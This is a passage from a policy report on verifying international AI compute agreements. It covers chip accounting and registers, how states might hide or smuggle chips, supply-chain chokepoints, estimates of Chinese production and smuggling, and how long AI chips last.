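Comparisons between chips and uranium are nonetheless common. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several proposals treat controlling chips as the counterpart of controlling fissile material. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Here, the difference between chips and fissile material affects which parts of nuclear accounting would still work.

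### The terms of the balance

A chip balance for one country over one year can take the same form as the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF):

M = S₀ + P + I − E − R − S₁

S₀ is the number of chips in the country at the start of the year, P is the number its factories make, I and E are imports and exports, R is the number retired, and S₁ is the number inspectors count at the end. M is the number missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country starts with 620,000 chips, makes none, imports 450,000, exports 30,000 and retires 40,000. It should have 1,000,000. If inspectors count 985,000, then 15,000 are missing.

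Baker's appendix on verifying accounts of AI chips lists the ways a state could falsify such a balance and proposes checks for each. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) pairs ten verification methods with ways to evade them. The following table draws on both.

| Term | Who holds the record | How a state could falsify it | What could check it |
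|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Data centre owners and the companies that sold the chips | Leave older chips out of the first declaration | Sellers' records, inspections |
| Production | Chip factories | Under-report output, or use undeclared machines or a secret factory | Counters on the machines, purchases of materials, monitoring of everything that leaves the site |
| Imports | Buyers, sellers and customs offices | Buy through shell companies, or divert shipments on the way | Foreign sellers' records, cameras and location tracking in transit |
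| Exports | The same | Report a sale of chips that never left | The foreign buyer's records |
| Retirements | Data centre operators and recyclers | Report working chips as destroyed | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction |
| Closing stock | Data centre operators | Hide chips in secret rooms, or move them during an inspection | Checks of serial numbers, building plans, inspectors at the exits |

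Most countries make no advanced AI chips, so their production term should be zero. Their balance depends heavily on imports, and the sellers keep their records abroad, where the importing government can't easily alter them. A country with its own chip factories can pressure the people who keep nearly all of the records.

Baker counts at least five layers of checks against anyone keeping many chips at undeclared sites, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. Nobody has yet run such a system for chips, so Baker bases this judgement on how well similar methods have worked in nuclear arms control. The system's reliability also depends on whether the layers can fail separately. Five independent checks that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch about 97%, but a government that controlled the factory, the customs office and the data centre might defeat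 several checks with one plan.

### What counting gains

Like fuel assemblies, chips are discrete items, so an honest and complete count has no measurement error. Serial numbers also show which chips are missing, which MUF can't do.

Inspectors could check a register by choosing serial numbers at random and asking the operator to produce those chips, so they would not need to look at every chip. The IAEA's sampling formula for containers gives the numbers below for a register of a million chips.

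| Chips removed from the registered stock | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 22,800 |

Baker did a similar calculation for a far larger stock of 2.5 billion chips. If a violation required 10,000 to 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items in its yearly inventories. Baker would also require sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after receiving it. Otherwise an operator could claim to have just shipped any chip that inspectors asked to see.

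An operator could still move a label from a good chip to a broken or cheaper one, just as a reactor operator could replace fuel rods with dummies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests giving chips identifiers that are hard to fake. Sampling also can't reveal a chip that nobody listed, because it tests only the chips on the register.

### Loose links to the inputs

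Two equations relate the amount of enriched uranium to its feed and tails, but no such equations relate chips to their inputs. A chip is valuable because of the pattern that a factory prints on its silicon. The silicon is conserved, but silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, so inspectors would learn nothing from a balance of it.

Inspectors could instead count wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories print chips. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, so 20,000 wafers can carry 1.2 million. The share of these chips that work is called the yield. If inspectors know only that the yield is between 60% and 70%, they can conclude only that the factory made between 720,000 and 840,000 working chips. If the true yield was 70%, the managers could report 60% and leave 120,000 working chips undeclared.

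A rule that factories must keep their rejects would make this harder. If managers reported a 60% yield when the true yield was 70%, they would have to show inspectors 480,000 faulty chips but would have only 360,000, so they would need to find another 120,000. The rejects would then serve somewhat like tails. However, manufacturers can sell a partly faulty chip with the faulty sections switched off, so inspectors would have to agree with them on what counts as a reject.

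Memory purchases also limit how many chips a factory could have made. Most AI chips are packaged with several stacks of high-speed memory, which often come from a different company. A factory that bought 5 million stacks could have finished at most a million chips with five stacks each, or 625,000 with eight. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the patterns on the wafers. All of these figures give only a maximum, and the factory may have made fewer chips.

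Retirements are even harder to check. Inspectors can in principle measure plutonium that an operator has written off as waste, but the fragments of a shredded chip may be impossible to match to a serial number. An operator who reports 40,000 chips as destroyed could keep 10,000 that still work and fill the bin with other electronic scrap. Baker would have inspectors or cameras monitor the destruction. Alternatively, operators could be required to store retired chips until they are obsolete, so that inspectors could still count them.

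Sastry and colleagues add that chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material. For the same reason, swipe samples from an empty hall would not show how many chips had run there.

### The count of Iraq's Scuds

UN inspectors have drawn up an item balance in a country whose government was hiding things from them. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) tried to account for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, the core of the force was 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union by 1988. By 1997, UNSCOM could account for 817 of them. If inspectors could account for the same share of a million chips, about 2,400 would still be missing.

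The account had a firm starting point because Iraq had imported the missiles, so its records were not the only ones of how many it had received. Most of the difficulty was in showing what had happened to missiles that no longer existed. The US Department of Defense estimates that Iraq fired about 88 in the Gulf War and that several more probably failed soon after launch. That estimate is uncertain by more than two missiles, so UNSCOM could not have reached 817 by relying on outside counts of the attacks.

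Iraq also said, but only in March 1992, that it had destroyed 85 missiles in 1991 with no inspectors present. It dug up remains for the UNSCOM teams sent to check, and the inspectors eventually accounted for 83 of the 85, so both of the missing missiles came from this group. The gap in the balance was therefore in retirements, even though a Scud is about 11 metres long and leaves much more wreckage than a chip.

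The balance covered only complete, imported missiles, but Iraq had also produced and tested similar ones. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, noted remaining questions about engines made in Iraq and about imported parts such as turbopumps and guidance systems. In 1998 the US government still believed that Iraq had a small force of Scuds, perhaps assembled from hidden guidance systems and Iraqi parts. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, later sorted the open questions about Iraq's weapons into 29 groups, some of which concerned missiles.

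After the invasion of 2003, American-led investigators found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds. They found Iraqi papers, apparently never shown to the UN, that listed all 819 by serial number and recorded what had happened to them. The UN inspectors' account was close to the truth, but it had not settled the matter, because nobody had an equally good account of what Iraq could build for itself. A country with its own chip factories would raise the same doubt. The inspectors also had unusual authority to go anywhere at any time, which followed a military defeat, and UNMOVIC warned that this was unlikely to be a blueprint for later inspections.

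### A million chips with and without a register

Suppose that nobody has kept a register of chips. Inspectors estimate from company accounts, shipping data and factory capacity that a country should have a million, with a standard error of 5%, or 50,000 chips. They then count every declared chip without a mistake. With a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about 82,000 chips. By the 3.29σ rule, the smallest loss detectable with 95% probability is

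3.29 × 50,000 = 164,500

or about 165,000 chips. All the uncertainty comes from the books, whereas at a plutonium plant it comes from measuring the material.

Now suppose that factories have registered every chip made since a certain date, and that this covers 700,000 of the million. The 5% error then applies only to the estimate for the 300,000 older chips, so it is 15,000 chips, and the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to about 49,000. If the register covers all million chips, the book stock has no error, and inspectors should notice even one missing chip in a full count.

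| Chips missing | Chance of an alarm, no register | Chance of an alarm, 700,000 registered | Full count against a complete register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 16% | Certain |
| 50,000 | 26% | 95% | Certain |
| 100,000 | 64% | Practically certain | Certain |
| 165,000 | 95% | Practically certain | Certain |

Real registers contain clerical mistakes. If one record in a thousand were wrong in a register of a million chips, inspectors would find about 1,000 discrepancies, and a state might hide some missing chips among them. But each discrepancy would concern a particular serial number, which inspectors could trace through the seller, the carrier and the data centre.

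Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. Without a register, a country could therefore have dozens of clusters of that size within the margin of error.

### Why concealment need not be random

All the percentages in the table assume that the state removes chips from the counted stock without changing the records. A state could hide chips more effectively by keeping them out of the records too. If its factory makes 100,000 chips and never registers them, the register lists 900,000 chips instead of a million. Inspectors then count 900,000, and the balance closes exactly. Repeating the count or employing more inspectors will not reveal the unregistered chips, because the count already matches the register.

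Measurement errors are also random, but someone hiding chips can look for the weakest record, such as the yield of a new production line or a batch of chips that a recycler destroyed before inspectors arrived. The 3.29σ rule describes how well a test detects a simple theft when the measurement errors are honest, not the most that a careful government could hide.

Where inspectors rely on an estimate, the government has another advantage, because it knows how many chips it has. If the estimate is 50,000 too low, officials can hide 50,000 chips and show the rest, and nothing will appear to be missing. If the country has a million chips and the estimate has a standard error of 5%, it will be at least 50,000 too low about one time in six.

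Inspectors need evidence from outside the ledger, such as wafer deliveries, memory purchases or staff testimony, to find chips that are missing from both the register and the count. In the wafer example, the yield was uncertain enough to hide 120,000 chips. A register based on that factory's own reports could match the count exactly and still omit that many.

### Copied models and rented chips

Even an accurate chip balance would not show what a country had done with its chips. An enrichment plant's product is nuclear material, so inspectors can measure it and count it in the next balance. The product of AI training is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. Someone can copy it or send it abroad without changing the number of chips anywhere.

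Sastry and colleagues see a significant limit to the nuclear comparison. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough for a state to build one, because the state also needs fissile material. But if someone publishes a model's weights, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without the computing power used to train it.

A state could also borrow chips between counts. Suppose it moves 50,000 declared chips to a hidden site after one annual inspection, trains a model for three months and returns them before the next. Both counts will be correct, and the state will still have the trained model. Inspectors could catch this with short-notice visits or cameras, but not with the annual balance.

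The state might not need to move any chips, since it could run the forbidden training in a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore propose checking use as well as ownership. Power meters and devices that record the data passing between chips could show whether a data centre did more work than it declared. Checking use reintroduces measurement error. If instruments could account for a year's work by a million chips only to within 5%, an invented figure, the gap would be 50,000 chip-years, equal to 200,000 chips working for three months. Baker and colleagues accept that methods using external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate significant error.

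A material balance for chips would also fail to show who uses them remotely. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese customers can rent the use of such chips from cloud companies. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power for AI, though this figure describes possible rentals, not measured ones. A balance for Chinese territory could account for every chip there and still miss this computing power, while an American balance would include the rented chips without showing who used them.

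*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify who their large customers are, what they intend to do and how much computing they use. Such checks work only where the host country requires them. Baker and colleagues point out that a country outside an agreement could rent its chips to a country inside it, so every country with large data centres would need to take part.

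### Registers, inspections and factory monitoring

Sastry and colleagues listed an international chip registry among their policy options in 2024, and later proposals have added detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have chipmakers report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global registry, which would also track the tools and components needed to make advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting and continuously monitoring chip factories, including auditing their stock, as highly feasible within a year, and building a secret chip supply chain as very difficult.

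Factory monitoring deserves priority because even a perfect count leaves managers able to report a falsely low yield, which is harder to do when inspectors watch chips being made and leaving the factory. But monitoring can't cover chips that left before it began. Wasil and colleagues note that these chips may need to be retrofitted or gradually replaced. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps still establish the location and owner of many of them.

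*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using owners' reports, supply records and inspections to find existing chips and consolidate them at monitored sites. It argues that supply records would help because even classified government programmes will probably have bought their chips through channels that were traceable at some point. This is plausible for programmes that began before an agreement, but a government that expected an agreement would have reason to buy chips through intermediaries beforehand.

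*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how many chips such a search might miss. It reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. According to the paper, much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million, or about 5% of production. The paper uses this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

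The bound is probably too high in one respect, since the untraced chips are unlikely to all belong to one government. It could also be too low, because a government could order a company to move some of its known chips to a secret site, and knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. The estimate also relies on the production figures being complete.

Inspectors could look for the hidden sites themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out a hidden site of that size with full confidence. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that, in an extreme case, a state could hide the same amount of computing power on the seabed. The project would be slow and so expensive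 that it would make sense only for concealment. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the construction than the finished site, although underwater microphones might help them detect the latter. The paper considers data centres in mines or excavated caverns easier to maintain, and so a more likely way to evade a treaty.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement to other methods. They expect inspectors to struggle with well-concealed sites and with training spread across many small ones. They have more confidence in tracking chips from factory to destruction, because this could work even if each site were small. However, they suggest that owners of small numbers of chips could be exempt. If 10,000 exempt owners held 20 chips each, 200,000 chips would be outside the register, and a government could assemble a large cluster from them.

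In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across small data centres with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, they judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. If states began registering chips only after those five years, inspectors would have to trace every chip made in the meantime as well as the stock that already exists.

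## Are AI chips scarce, and how few plants make them?

Most states have no separated plutonium and little or no highly enriched uranium (HEU), so inspectors learn something when they find either. AI chips are far more common. By the end of 2025, companies had bought chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025.

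### The world stock and its owners

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from financial data. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits AI chip revenue by model and divides each model's share by its average price. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. It estimates the number of Amazon chips largely from the size of the data centres that house them, and the number of Huawei chips by combining analysts' counts.

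Because some chips are much more powerful than others, Epoch AI converts them all to H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, so one of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3. The 20 million therefore measures computing power, and inspectors could not check it just by counting chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges for its estimates where it can, and the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom. That implies a standard error of 20 to 25% for a typical figure. The total should be more accurate, since errors for different companies partly cancel and Nvidia, the largest seller, discloses the most. But even if the total's standard error were 10%, or 2 million H100-equivalents, the smallest loss that a full count could reliably detect under the 3.29σ rule would be about 6.6 million, a third of everything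 sold. This figure applies to outsiders using public information, and a verifier with access to the sellers' books could detect much smaller losses.

The total also covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and it does not subtract retired chips. It counts chips when sellers deliver them, which may be months before anyone switches them on. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

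The stock kept growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity was growing 2.6 times a year, which would bring it to roughly 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if that rate held all year. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

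Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The United States has received 72% of the computing power sold since 2022, and China about 10%.

This concentration would help a verifier, because auditing five companies would cover most of the stock. The other 29% amounts to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns part of that to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese buyers, but leaves a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other". It also records who owns the chips rather than who uses them. OpenAI, for example, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but rents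 nearly all of them from cloud companies.

### What a large lawful stock can hide

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 1.5% of the world stock at the end of 2024 and 0.5% a year later. If the stock were 52 million, it would be 0.2%. Someone building such a cluster would order the same servers, cooling equipment and power supplies as the owners of lawful data centres, often from the same suppliers. An order for a few thousand AI chips is routine, whereas an order for weapon-grade uranium would stand out because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it.

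Finding a chip also proves little, because almost every country with a technology industry has some. Inspectors who found a rack of AI chips would need to know whether those chips were registered and what their owner was using them for.

A chip found in a country is stronger evidence of smuggling if it could not have been exported there lawfully. Under American export rules in January 2026, Nvidia could not sell its powerful B200 chip to China, so a B200 in a Chinese data centre suggested smuggling. The older H200 used to suggest the same. That month, however, the United States began to consider licences for selling H200s to China, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 in China may now be there lawfully, and only its serial number and the licence records could show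 whether it is.

### Four steps in making a chip

AI chips are common, but making one takes four steps that only a handful of companies can carry out at the highest level.

To print the finest patterns on a wafer, a factory needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Each is about the size of a bus, and ASML delivers a few dozen a year.

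The factory then makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the dies for nearly all advanced AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but make far fewer AI chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic die. Manufacturers stack several layers of memory and connect the stack to the die through thousands of tiny wires. In the last step, advanced packaging, a plant mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory.

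| Step | Companies at the leading edge in 2026 | What China can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Older deep ultraviolet machines, with repeated printing of each layer |
| Logic dies | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind in AI chips | SMIC, which packs in about half as many transistors per square millimetre |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and XMC, which are just starting, or slower ordinary memory |
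| Advanced packaging | TSMC for most AI chips, plus a few rivals such as Intel and Amkor | Huawei's Chinese packaging partners |

With so few makers, inspectors could watch production at a small number of sites and check the companies' records against one another. For example, they could compare the number of memory stacks a manufacturer shipped with the number the packaging plant received. Nvidia alone takes about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by one estimate for 2026, so a few large customers would account for most of the memory in these records.

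A register of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would be shorter still. Only ASML has built a working production model, and buyers need its engineers and spare parts to keep one running. Iran's centrifuges, by contrast, are hard to track because a workshop can make thousands of small, similar machines. A register of the older deep ultraviolet lithography machines would be longer, because far more of them are in use and Japan's Nikon sells them too.

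### Are chips easier to control than nuclear goods?

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Nuclear export controls cover dual-use items such as special steels and vacuum pumps, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Sastry and colleagues count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of these items, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

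The comparison favours chips partly because it sets a vacuum pump, one of many things an enrichment plant needs, against an extreme ultraviolet machine, the hardest single thing to obtain in the chip industry. Complete plants would be a closer match. That comparison still favours chips, but by less, since 12 states have a working enrichment or reprocessing plant and only a few places in the world can make leading AI chips.

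Whether a buyer could do without the sellers also matters more than how many sellers there are. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all built centrifuge plants despite export controls, using decades-old designs, and such plants can be small enough to hide. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers, so a state would find it very hard to build one in secret.

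AI Frontiers' commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues the opposite. It describes nuclear controls as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. In its view, AI has no such input. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, Chinese companies can in time copy what TSMC and ASML do, and controls give them a reason to hurry. Developers can also do more with less hardware, and if openly published models are good enough for most purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

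The commentary makes nuclear inputs look more controllable than they are. Uranium is common, and the ability to enrich it, though scarce, has spread to 11 states. The commentary's point about time is stronger, because uranium-235 will always need to be separated from uranium-238, while no physical law prevents companies other than TSMC from making the chips. The weight of this objection depends on how many chips China can already make or smuggle.

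### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and even its past output is disputed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists several estimates of its 2025 production. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 chips, the brokerage Bernstein at 700,000, and the research firm SemiAnalysis at 805,000. The paper's own estimate is about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents.

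The Commerce Department's figure falls outside that range, though the two estimates may measure different things. You et al. suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely in China. Many of Huawei's chips were not. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips, before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024.

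For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which is more than the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei reached the top of its forecast range and Nvidia the bottom.

Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than logic dies do. If all 1.5 million chips were its new 950 model, which has two dies of about 400 mm² each, the dies would fit on about 21,000 wafers. If only one die in three worked, Huawei would need about 63,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the dies, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so the dies for Huawei's whole year of chips would take about a month of SMIC's capacity.

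Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The remaining 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in large quantities. Huawei built a version of the 950 around this slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. It is meant for the stage of running an AI model that needs memory bandwidth least.

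The commentary predicted this kind of substitution, and it weakens a check that a verifier might rely on, because counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory would miss half of Huawei's expected output. SMIC similarly uses older lithography machines to print fine patterns, which takes more steps and costs more. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. In each case China still gets chips, though with less computing power for its money.

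The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That can't be right if Huawei already makes almost 4% as much as Nvidia. But the claim is close to Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, which puts Nvidia's output in 2026 at nearly 200 times Huawei's.

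A verifier cares about the absolute number of chips produced, while output as a share of Nvidia's is useful for judging who is ahead in AI. A million H100-equivalents is enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be a small fraction of Nvidia's output but about as much as the whole world had running at the end of 2025.

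### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock but a third of China's. The table compares the yearly estimates with Huawei's output.

| | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
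|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000 to 240,000 |
| Huawei's output, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000 to 620,000 |
| Smuggled into China, 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Smuggled into China, 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

Smuggling may have brought nearly as much computing power into China as Huawei produced, but the estimate for smuggling has a much wider range. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, one starting with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legal supply chains, and the other with the market for banned chips inside China.

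The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China and suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The other cases are much smaller. In one, prosecutors in Florida described a fake property company that helped ship 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

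In the other large case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips number roughly 50,000, more than a third of the total. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China, because a gap in the accounting does not show where the missing chips are.

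To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling is uncovered. It uses a central value of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if the authorities and the press had uncovered 80% of smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had uncovered 10%. After discounting doubtful allegations, Epoch AI reaches a central estimate of 530,000 by this method.

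The market-based method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and its estimate for the whole period is 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then averages the results of the two methods, which makes the final range narrower than either. The narrower range is reasonable to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both.

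Earlier estimates were lower, though the ranges overlap. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this evidence patchy and probably unreliable.

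Customs records can point to smuggling that no one has caught. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade figures can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

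Similarly, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to probable users in China, including universities. Selling these chips is legal in China, so buyers there have little reason to hide their purchases, and investigators can find records of them. If China joined an agreement limiting its own chips, importers would have a reason to hide their purchases, and much of this evidence could disappear.

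The smuggling record supports the commentary's claim that export controls leak, but it is weaker evidence about how an inspected system would perform, because the United States imposed the controls on its own, without a register of chips or inspectors who could count them in China. The Megaspeed case also shows that even an informal count can expose a large gap.

### Which chokepoint will last longer?

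For now, chip production is a tighter chokepoint than uranium enrichment. No state can make leading AI chips without ASML's machines, whereas many states could build a small centrifuge plant. Lithography will probably remain a chokepoint the longest, because Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030. Memory is harder to control, because Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly and Huawei has already found a way to do without the best memory.

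Over several decades, the nuclear chokepoint should hold better than the chip one. A uranium bomb will need highly enriched uranium in 2050, as it did in 1945, and every way of enriching uranium will leave tails. ASML and TSMC have a commercial lead that a determined rival could erode. That lead will also be less useful to a verifier if developers learn to do the same work with fewer or simpler chips.

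Either chokepoint works only if governments want to use it. The American rule of January 2026 could allow a million H200 chips into China. An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so these chips would exceed, in total computing power, Huawei's expected output for the year and the central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

Even complete control over future production would not account for chips already sold. By the end of 2025, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports and its own production. Including smuggled chips, its stock was between 1.5 and 2.8 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the users are. An agreement based on these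 figures would start with an initial count uncertain by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and inspecting TSMC's factories would not reduce that uncertainty.

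## How long does a count of AI chips stay meaningful?

Even a perfect count of a country's AI chips would soon start to go out of date. The number of chips changes mostly over several years, as some break and owners replace others that still work but no longer earn enough to pay for their electricity. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable AI models with less computing power, which reduces the number of chips a state would need to hide and could make a count misleading within a year or two.

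### How often chips fail

One of the best records of chip failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years from 2012. It held 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which summarises a study by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), reports that GPUs began failing unexpectedly in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding. Failures were more common where cooling was poor and use was heavy.

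Estimates of GPU failure from the Titan data differ widely. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting GPU failures, uses a cleaned set of 19,319 of the machine's GPUs. About 22% had a serious failure: 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the computer and 3,093 had a memory error that the hardware could not correct. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the average time to failure at 2.8 years and derives a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, about 59% would have failed within three years. The 2.8-year average probably leaves out GPUs still working when their records ended, which would make the chips look much less durable than they were.

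In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the common claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous source who was apparently paid for an interview. He notes that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled section of the Titan supercomputer survived for three years.

Newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as the older A100. But a chip can still work after an error. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 recent Nvidia GPUs for 855 days and found that their servers were available 99.5% of the time. Staff could clear many of the errors by resetting a GPU or restarting its server.

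Higher published rates often count something other than dead chips. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* repeats an estimate of 9% a year from Meta's training of Llama 3, but that figure appears to count faults that interrupted training. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, without saying how many were chip failures. Network links fail too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. Frequent crashes in large clusters are therefore weak evidence that chips wear out quickly.

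### When a working chip is no longer worth running

Owners may retire a chip long before it breaks. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a limited power supply has to choose which chips to run. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. On those figures, replacing A100s with B100s would produce two and a half times as much work from the same power supply.

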